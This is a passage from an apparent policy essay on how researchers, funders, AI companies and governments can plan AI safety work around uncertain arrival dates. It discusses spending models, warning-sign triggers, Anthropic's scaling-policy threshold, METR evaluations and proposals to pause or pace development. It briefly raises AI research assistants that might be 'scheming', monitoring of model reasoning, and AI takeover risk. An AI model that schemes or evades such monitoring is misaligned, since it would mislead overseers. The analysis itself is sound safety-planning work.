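| Foundational theory | Decades, if people work alone | Low | AI might continue it | Very valuable if the theory is right |

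Monitoring is the clearest example of research that depends on current methods. Hobbhahn's preferred version works only if models reason in readable text that reflects their real reasons. If they stopped doing so, he would rely mainly on control methods that don't need readable reasoning. This fallback protects the plan against a change in methods, but not against a later date.

Ord notes that large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote, and that by 2035 the leading companies and core technology could both be different. He recommends less enthusiasm for work tailored to today's world and more openness to ideas that wouldn't work in it. Tests of AI models can become outdated much sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.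 Greenblatt's claim that work for early dates stays useful later is therefore more convincing for security and experienced teams than for any particular test.

### Could AI finish the work?

The formula at the start of this section gives unfinished research no value, which is wrong if AI can finish it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people can use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to direct the research of future AIs. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to work on. The argument applies especially to agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that have goals and make decisions, which could take people decades to make practical.

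Allowing for unfinished work changes the calculation:

expected value = full value × (chance of finishing in time + fraction of value kept if unfinished × chance of not finishing in time)

In a reply to Nesov, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. But keeping even a tenth of the value would raise a ten-year project's expected value from 4% to 14% of the full value under the concentrated forecast, and from 31% to 38% under the broad one. Under the concentrated forecast, the project would still have to do about seven times as much good as a two-year project to be worth choosing. Charbel-Raphaël also warned that flawed theory could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will still matter.

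An agenda also needs someone to run it. Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that company leaders, or AI systems they trust, would have to choose to pursue it, so theorists should work on their own credibility now. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that outsiders can direct publicly available models themselves. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep much of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate that research. METR's analysis of Anthropic already relied on unreleased models, so outsiders may well have to work with weaker AI than the companies do.

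The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can shorten a slow project. If AI does half of a ten-year project ten times as fast, the project still takes 5.5 years. If it does 80% at that speed, the project takes 2.8 years.

| Share of a ten-year project that AI does ten times as fast | New length | In time, concentrated | In time, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 4% | 31% |
| Half | 5.5 years | 41% | 47% |
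| 80% | 2.8 years | 93% | 66% |

The remaining steps might consist of waiting for students to gain experience, or for one result before starting on the next. One reader summed up *a note about differential technological development* as saying that most alignment research can't be done in parallel. If so, a million AI researchers would help much less than their number suggests, though faster ones could still help. Another reply to Nesov gives the example of research on ageing, which has to follow people for years. Collecting this data now makes future AI more useful, because AI can't go back and collect it.

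Jurkovic suggests delaying engineering-heavy work until AI greatly reduces the labour involved. Suppose a project would take 24 months at today's speed, and AI will double that speed in a year. A team that starts today finishes in 18 months, while one that waits a year finishes in 24 but spends only 12 of them on the project. Waiting saves six months of labour but delays the result by six months, so it makes sense only if the team has something better to do in the meantime and the result can wait.

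Handing work to AI also requires a period in which AI can do research and people can still direct it. Davidson thinks METR's findings make it moderately more likely that full automation of AI research would lead to accelerating progress and then superintelligence. If that happened, the period could be very short, leaving researchers little time to decide what to ask for. Hobbhahn tentatively suggested that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out instead of doing much of the empirical research themselves. A proposal is most useful if it includes a way to check the answer, since the AI doing the work might be mistaken or scheming. Early work therefore seems more valuable when it produces clear questions, checks and data than when it produces results that AI could soon reproduce easily.

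### Why individuals specialise and fields hedge

Researchers benefit from concentrating on one subject. Splitting their time between two means learning both, and a half-finished PhD is worth much less than half as much as a finished one. But a field benefits from spreading its researchers across topics, because the hundredth person on a topic usually adds less than the tenth.

Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 60% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of arriving late. The good they do in each case grows with the square root of the effort spent preparing for it. A researcher who splits their time equally between the two cases achieves only a third as much on each as a full-time specialist.

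| How the researchers organise themselves | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Everyone divides their time equally | 5.8 |
| Everyone specialises in early arrival | 6.0 |
| 69 specialise in early arrival and 31 in late arrival | 7.2 |

In the best arrangement, each person prepares for only one date, and 31 people prepare for the date they consider less likely. If everyone prepared for the likelier date, the field would lose about a sixth of the achievable value and have nothing ready for a late arrival. A researcher therefore needs to know what others are working on, as well as which date is more likely.

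Planning research around the same date also exposes everyone to the same forecasting error. If the whole field had chosen projects to suit Lifland's 2035 median for TED-AI, and replaced them all when he brought it forward by seven years, it would have abandoned a lot of half-finished work.

A forecast that is a good reason not to start a project can be a poor reason to stop it once it is under way, because only the remaining time matters when deciding whether to continue. In the example used for Ord's book, a new five-year project has about a 20% chance of producing results in time, while one due to finish at the end of 2027 has a 50% chance.

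### Does the field neglect long projects or early arrival?

Ord thinks people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five or more years. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for early arrival, but AI safety professionals already do a lot. He sees far more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. Forethought treats leverage separately from probability, and adjusting for it could justify some of that imbalance. Ord says the current neglect of safety work can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

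The opposing complaint is that much of the field's research would be too slow if AI came early. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, concerns problems that would remain even if AI reliably did what its developers wanted. It urges people who write research agendas not to assume that direct research is the answer, and to consider what to do if timelines are short. In a reply to Ord, its author reported seeing almost no research on how to solve these problems if timelines are short.

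The essay describes four alternatives. Researchers could look for topics that help with all the problems, or try to steer AI development so that a superintelligence is more likely to solve them. Developers could pause, or they could build human-level assistants first and use them for the research. In a reply to Ord, the author favours more effort on delaying AI. Mowshowitz supports that conclusion for 2027, having seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it that soon.

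Both complaints could be right. Researchers can talk constantly about early arrival while most of their projects would take longer than that to produce useful results, and still neglect unusually good ten-year projects. Ord wrote before the November revisions, which weaken his case for starting new five-year projects but not for keeping some long projects in the field's portfolio. The essay's proposal is reasonable under either forecast, because an agenda that states what would be usable in one year and what would need ten lets other researchers see which arrival dates still need preparation.

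## How should funders spread money across possible dates?

A funder preparing for advanced AI has to decide how fast to spend and which arrival dates to plan for. These are separate decisions, but they are easy to confuse because people who expect AI soon usually want to spend quickly. Work for late dates can take decades to pay off, so its funding often has to start now, while some money for an early arrival could wait until the last few months before it.

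| | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent now | Safeguards built with existing techniques | Student outreach that produces senior researchers in the 2030s |
| Money saved | A reserve for the final months | A larger fund for the 2030s or 2040s |

### A model of the spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder buys some research, buys some influence over AI developers and governments, and invests the rest. The savings grow by 20% a year at first, roughly the recent growth of the effective altruism community's wealth, and by 8.5% later. With Cook's best guesses for the settings, research and influence change each year as follows:

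change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence

Returns diminish quickly because the exponents are small. Doubling a year's research spending buys only 23% more research. The competition factor shrinks as more people try to influence AI companies. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. Influence also loses half its value in under three years, compared with about 23 years for research, because the companies that listen to a funder may stop being the important ones.

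The arrival forecast enters in the funder's goal:

overall chance of success = sum over all dates of (chance of arrival then × chance of success with the research and influence in place by then × discount)

The discount rate is 2% a year, to account for other disasters that could make the work useless. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle. A computer searches for the best spending schedule. The table shows the average share of the fund spent each year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule.

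| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Actual spending at the time was at most about 3% a year. If safety is hard, the funder should spend fastest when AI is near and slowest when it is far off, because a later date leaves time to save for the large effort needed to reach the steep part of the curve.

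The exact rates are not very reliable. The model has about 40 settings, and Cook sometimes spent only five minutes guessing a value. The model also leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for late dates. When Cook later drew nearly all the settings at random to reflect uncertainty about their values, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. That result supports spending faster than funders did in 2022, but not as fast as 35% a year.

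### What the shape of the forecast changes

The forecasts in that table differ in width as well as in date. The earliest forecast puts 25% of its probability on the three years before its median, while the 2040 forecast spreads 25% over the twenty years after its median. Readers therefore can't use the table to separate the effect of an early forecast from that of a narrow one.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, came closer by mixing two forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. An equal mixture has a median of 2030 and a middle half running from 2026 to 2041. A funder whose confidence in the early forecast moves between 40% and 60% barely needs to change the schedule. Being sure of the wrong forecast is much more costly. Switching to the right schedule raises the chance of success by about 40% for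 someone who was wrongly sure of the later forecast, and by about 20% for someone wrongly sure of the early one. (These are proportional increases, and Cook's detailed results partly conflict with them. There, the largest gains go to people who were wrongly sure of early arrival, particularly if safety is hard.)

A simpler calculation shows why a broad forecast is hard for a funder to plan around. Suppose a fund earns no interest and its owner plans to spend it evenly over either five or ten years. The table uses the two lognormal forecasts with a five-year median.

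| | Concentrated | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year budget: average share unspent when AI arrives | 13% | 28% |
| Five-year budget: chance that the money runs out first | 50% | 50% |
| Ten-year budget: average share unspent when AI arrives | 47% | 45% |
| Ten-year budget: chance that the money runs out first | 4% | 31% |

Under the concentrated forecast, the funder can lower the risk of running out of money by accepting that more may go unspent, or the reverse. Under the broad forecast, even a ten-year budget has a large chance of running out, and it still leaves nearly half the money unspent on average. Spending a fixed share of the remaining money each year works better. At 20% a year, the funder spends about half the money within three years and has 11% left after ten.

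This front-loaded pattern fits what Cook and Corlouer expected of their second model, which covers people's effort instead of money. Their lognormal forecasts gave AI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. They thought that adding some chance of early arrival would raise spending at the start but leave the later schedule much the same. A broad forecast with a real chance of arrival next year is therefore a reason to spend quickly now and slow down later, rather than spend at a steady, moderate rate.

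### Is money any use after AI arrives?

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money left unspent when AI arrives is worthless. In an older model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the funder can still do good with leftover money if the AI is friendly, so the best spending rate is much lower. With a median arrival date only ten years away, it is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. In an earlier draft of that model, leftover money had no value, and the best schedule was to spend far more each decade, in some cases the whole budget at once.

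In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill argues for saving until donors can hire AI in place of people. Carol N (2026) reports in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that a draft of his argument suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks 30–50% is better. Ignoring investment returns, 5% works out to spending about 1.5% of the remaining money each year, and 30–50% to spending 10–18%.

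Carol N objects that people may have lost their influence by then, so giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would amount to letting it take over. Carol N also objects that other donors will have grown richer. Someone with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If they wait until their money has grown tenfold, and the $100 billion a year that other donors could eventually give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, their $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

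A commenter on Carol N's post quotes a harsher view from Mowshowitz, who expects that by the time the investments pay off, humanity will either have already lost or be winning and have plenty of money. Carol N replies that much of the dispute comes from a difference in aims. MacAskill thinks that futures where humanity survives vary enormously in value, and a donor trying to reach the best of them may be able to do more during the intelligence explosion. A donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has much less reason to wait.

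### Why funders can't simply spend faster

The grant-maker Coefficient Giving wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main limit on its impact. In memos, people at the February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money.

Because returns fall as annual spending rises, spending a sum quickly buys less research. With Cook's exponent for research, a sum spread evenly over ten years buys about five times as much as the same sum spent in one year, ignoring interest and research that becomes outdated. Spending it over two years instead of one buys about 60% more. These figures assume that the field's capacity to use money well is fixed, but grants can expand it by training people and building organisations. MacAskill says that spending now on things that let donors give more, and more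 effectively, at the crucial time will often look best. Carol N, whose view on this is closer to MacAskill's than their percentages suggest, replies that ordinary grants do much the same, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust.

Poor grants can do lasting damage. Forethought warns that overspending can attract grifters and distort the field. A badly chosen project can also tie up scarce researchers for years. Cook and Corlouer mention that heavy spending on AI risk might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in it. In their main equations, every dollar adds to research or influence, so no grant can do harm. The spending rates they find optimal are therefore probably too high for a funder who struggles to tell good projects from bad.

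Coefficient Giving has accepted some of this risk to move faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It still expects to turn down many good proposals. There is no public evidence yet on whether faster decisions have led to worse grants.

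### Grants that suit particular dates

Forethought advises funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, but it acknowledges that the best opportunities might already have funding by then, because governments and other donors would have had longer to notice the risk.

Forethought's examples of grants whose value depends heavily on the date include:

- **Outreach to school and university students** does much less good if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045, because the students need time to become useful.
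- **Support for candidates for state or junior national office** pays off more in the later scenarios, when the winners may have moved up to more powerful positions.
- **A safety research community in China** would take a long time to build, and Chinese attitudes to safety are more likely to matter if AI comes late.
- **Detailed plans that use existing techniques** are most valuable if AI comes early.

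The spending model is a poor guide to grants that support junior politicians because it uses an average rate of decay for influence. Cook guesses that influence shrinks at a rate of 25% a year, which leaves 8% of it after ten years, but a politician's influence may grow over that time.

A forecast concentrated on near dates leads to a very different list. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 13 November 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. Jurkovic recommends that people in nontechnical jobs work towards a pause or an aggressive slowdown within six to 12 months, by lobbying AI companies or California's government, or the federal government if there is a much more serious incident than the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are not doing work likely to have an effect that soon.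 A funder who shared this forecast would have little reason to fund student outreach, and more than half of a three-year grant made today would pay for work after the median date.

### When the fund itself depends on AI

Shares in AI companies are likely to rise most if AI advances quickly, but that may also be when money is hardest to use. Forethought points out that investing in today's leading companies works best if AI arrives early. If it arrives late, the shares could crash in an AI winter, or other companies could overtake today's leaders.

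The table shows a made-up case in which AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. A dollar does only a fifth as much good if AI arrives early, because the funder runs out of projects.

| | Early | Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 in AI shares becomes | $4.00 | $0.50 | $2.25 |
| $1 in a broad index fund becomes | $1.30 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Good done by each dollar | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Good done through AI shares | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
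| Good done through the index fund | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.78 |

The index fund does more good even though the AI shares earn far more on average. The general rule is:

expected good = average return × average good per dollar + covariance of the two

For the AI shares, the covariance is negative and cancels about half of the first term. The AI shares do better overall if a dollar does more than about 30% as much good after an early arrival as after a late one. If MacAskill is right about hiring AI workers, the shares do better by a wide margin.

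A crash could also make money less necessary. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Another suggested such a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth much less in that world. But grantees would still owe the salaries they had already promised, so a funder could keep money for multi-year commitments in safer investments.

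Chen suspects that several large AI safety funders are heavily exposed to AI, and the next wave of donors will be too. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan adds that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how highly investors value those companies.

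### What funders say they are doing

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed more in August 2026 than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants writes that their own AI timelines and those of experts have shortened, but that most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes a long time. In 2025, it set up a team to plan for transformative AI within a few years. Its other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across dates.

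Earlier dates are only part of the reason for the faster pace. Coefficient Giving also expects much more money from other donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) gives the same reasoning for speeding up global health grants. A growing AI safety budget is therefore weak evidence about the arrival date a funder expects.

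Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Grants this long don't look like bets that everything important will happen in 2027, though both groups could do useful work before then.

In the February 2026 survey, AI safety leaders rated whether different risks should get more or less of the field's resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Attempts by people to seize power using AI scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go to this risk. Work on making the future better scored +0.51, and takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. Respondents whose median AGI date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on the risk of misaligned AI, while those with later medians leaned substantially towards spending less. This roughly matches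 Forethought's view that preventing AI takeover matters most for earlier dates and improving the future for later ones.

Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work they thought most needed significantly more money. Advocacy, policy and corporate advocacy ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. These answers concern changes to existing spending, so a low score doesn't mean respondents thought the work unimportant. One critic noted that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others wanted everything to grow.

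The survey didn't ask how to divide money between early and late dates, and Coefficient Giving doesn't publish that breakdown for its grants. We also can't tell what share of its money it spends each year without knowing how much its donors have set aside for AI safety. Giving away $1 billion a year would use 30% of a $3.3 billion fund but 3% of a $33 billion one, so the same budget could be close to Cook and Corlouer's fastest schedule or no faster than the rate they criticised in 2022.

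## Can laboratories and governments wait for warning signs?

A company or government that can't settle on an arrival date can tie its plans to what AI can do instead. It might promise to slow development once AI doubles the pace of AI research, whether that happens in 2026 or 2040. Planners call such a rule a trigger, and it seems to make forecasts unnecessary. But it works only if the sign comes early enough:

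warning time − time taken to notice the sign and decide ≥ lead time

Warning time is the time between the sign and the milestone, and lead time is how long a response takes to be ready for use once work on it starts. A planner therefore still needs a forecast, but only of the warning time.

### An 18-month response and a 12-month warning

Suppose a government needs 18 months to pass a law and train inspectors, and the warning sign it is waiting for appears 12 months before a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Even if officials act the same day, the inspectors start work six months after SAR arrives. If officials take three months to notice the sign and agree on what to do, the inspectors start nine months after SAR arrives. The government could do part of the work in advance, find a quicker response, delay SAR or choose an earlier sign.

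An earlier sign can still come too late if progress speeds up. Suppose it appears when AI needs 100 times more effective compute to reach the milestone. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the warning lasts 24 months, which is enough. At twice that pace it lasts 12 months, and if the pace doubles again halfway through, it lasts nine. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled therefore matters for triggers even to someone who doubts SAR will arrive in 2027.

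If AI research is automated earlier, every later milestone could arrive earlier by the same amount. But progress could also accelerate after automation, and Davidson thinks METR's findings make this more likely. The milestones would then come closer together, so a government that waits for automated research as its warning of superintelligence could have very little time to act.

### Missed signs and false alarms

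Warning signs are also unreliable. Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving two years from now and is otherwise decades away. A test raises the alarm in 80% of cases where the milestone is close and in 20% of cases where it isn't. The table shows what would happen in 100 such cases if the response takes 18 months.

| | Milestone is two years away (30 cases) | Milestone is decades away (70 cases) |
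|---|---|---|
| Start now | 30 ready in time | 70 unnecessary responses |
| Wait for the alarm | 24 ready in time, 6 not | 14 unnecessary responses |

Waiting avoids 56 unnecessary responses but leaves the government unprepared six times. It is better only if being unprepared once does less than about nine times as much harm as one unnecessary response. KatjaGrace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. On that view, waiting for this alarm is the worse policy.

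Benchmarks could easily cause false alarms. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in OpenAI's and Google's own work with the length that benchmark scores imply. The benchmark length was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If task lengths double every four months, a trigger based on the benchmark length would go off about 20 months before AI could do tasks of that length in OpenAI's work. Naam found that the gap at OpenAI was growing, so the delay could be longer.

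### Why triggers suit a broad forecast

Some responses, such as a slowdown or keeping the emergency team on standby, are a burden for every year they last. A perfect warning sign that appears two years ahead would let them start later. It would cut their average length from 13.3 years to about two under the broad forecast with a five-year median, but only from 5.4 years to about two under the concentrated one, because there the planner already has a fair idea of when to start.

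A broad forecast also causes problems for triggers. It gives about a one in five chance that AI arrives within 18 months, which is too soon for the government to complete its response, even if it starts today. If AI takes much longer, there is more time for false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 20% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in ten years is 89%, and officials may then take the next alarm less seriously.

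### How Anthropic's threshold works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and the safeguards a company should have in place when its models reach them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways:

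- **Replacement.** A model could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The acceleration test should give an earlier warning, because AI could double the pace of progress long before it can replace everyone. But a company may not notice the acceleration until later, as happened in 2026.

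| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Anthropic has the models that METR later assesses |
| August | Anthropic reports publicly that AI has sped up its research by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its share prospectus warns that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
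| 10 November | It says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

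If the July models did cross the threshold, Anthropic took nearly four months to say so, which would use up about a third of a 12-month warning. The public also got a weaker warning than METR did. Brinsa reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August report, called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two.

As Zinner notes, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already taken place, so it is sensible to let expectations count toward a threshold. But outsiders can't judge such a threshold without seeing the forecasts. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it had METR redact forecasts for future models.

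### What happens after the alarm

A trigger needs both risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast danger, and capability restraint, the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, draws this distinction in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026).

Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to pausing unilaterally if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical development activity, use AI to look for threats from staff or from AI systems, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

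This change lengthens the lead time of the strongest response. A company can pause its own training in days, but if it will stop only when others do, the lead time includes the time rivals and governments take to agree. A threshold that once gave enough warning for a pause may now be reached too late.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic's reason is that acting alone could leave it behind without making the industry safer. That may be a reasonable view of competition, but it means that meeting the threshold would not by itself make the company slow down.

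### Models are outgrowing the tests

Models can also become too capable for the tests that would give the warning. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports. METR called measurements in that range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates for models above 16 hours. A government that had chosen a task length of one month as its trigger couldn't have told whether a model had reached it.

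METR's update of 20 November added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but research abilities are still getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warned. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

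Those results suggest that models still lack some of the judgement that research requires, which is mildly reassuring about the replacement test. But experts have to grade much of this work, so the results take longer to obtain and are easier to dispute. Tasks that a computer can grade give faster results, but models soon master them.

Poor tests also make it harder for a company to show that it is still below a threshold. METR had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 report for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

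### Slowing down to get more warning

If the lead time is too long, a company or government can slow AI development to delay the arrival date. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should improve AI more slowly so that work on reducing the risks could keep up.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

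annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a wait could work in practice. The developer files a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor and then uses that version only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait starts at ten days and could rise to 90. Training can continue in the meantime, because stopping it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

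The next table gives estimates of how much each measure would delay AI. Most come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the estimate for the limit on computing power comes from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
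|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| Using at most 15% of computing power to improve AI, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

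These estimates aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other figures come from the project itself. Lifland assumes, generously, that the 60–90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. He thinks the estimate for the late training run is slightly too low.

The waits have limited effects because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude are needed after AI starts improving itself. If all research stopped for 14 days for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that.

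A 60–90-day wait would lengthen a 12-month warning of TED-AI to 15.5 to 17 months, even if the whole delay came after the warning sign. That is still less than the 18 months the government needs to respond, though a one-year delay would be enough.

### Better brakes, or an immediate pause?

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, which would reduce the time needed to start a later slowdown without delaying AI development now.

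The AI Futures Project wants to act immediately. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a trigger that gives a few months' warning would help little.

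They also disagree about whether to rely on thresholds at all. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises plans that let a company continue until auditors reject its argument that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. In Häggström's version, the car is in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, so the driver can't see the edge either. Westover's driver is unsure of the lead time, and Häggström's is also unsure of the warning time. Both uncertainties are reasons to slow down before a warning sign appears.

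### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a pause is competition. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This effect is limited by how much Chinese progress depends on American work, so their argument supports a modest slowdown better than a long one by the United States alone.

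Another objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November plan. Compulsory audits and risk assessments weigh more heavily on small companies, but the waiting period would mainly restrict the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and compliant companies to remain liable for harm. Those aren't obvious demands for a company seeking protection.

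Westover fears a different kind of capture, in which companies might carry on as before but with official approval. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to let progress continue.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, because progress depends on investors' momentum, which would be hard to restart. If so, a one-year pause would move each date back by a year and also lower the hazard rate afterwards, lengthening the right tail. KatjaGrace thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable.

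Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks that halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has settled what that means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway once rapid progress alarms them, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

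### Can expecting AI soon make it arrive sooner?

A forecast can affect the date it predicts. Suppose two companies would each reach a milestone in four years at their current pace, or in three if they rushed. If both believe a forecast of three years, each expects the other to rush, so both rush and the forecast comes true. A forecast of four years can also come true, if both companies believe it and are content to keep their current pace.

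Critics accuse Anthropic of using its belief that advanced AI will arrive early to justify this kind of race. In Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy, Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

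Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence as well as "to the top", and encouraging others to do both. He doesn't think this is worth it, because Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate and Amodei himself says the strategy also works from second place. He reads the prospectus as going further and saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

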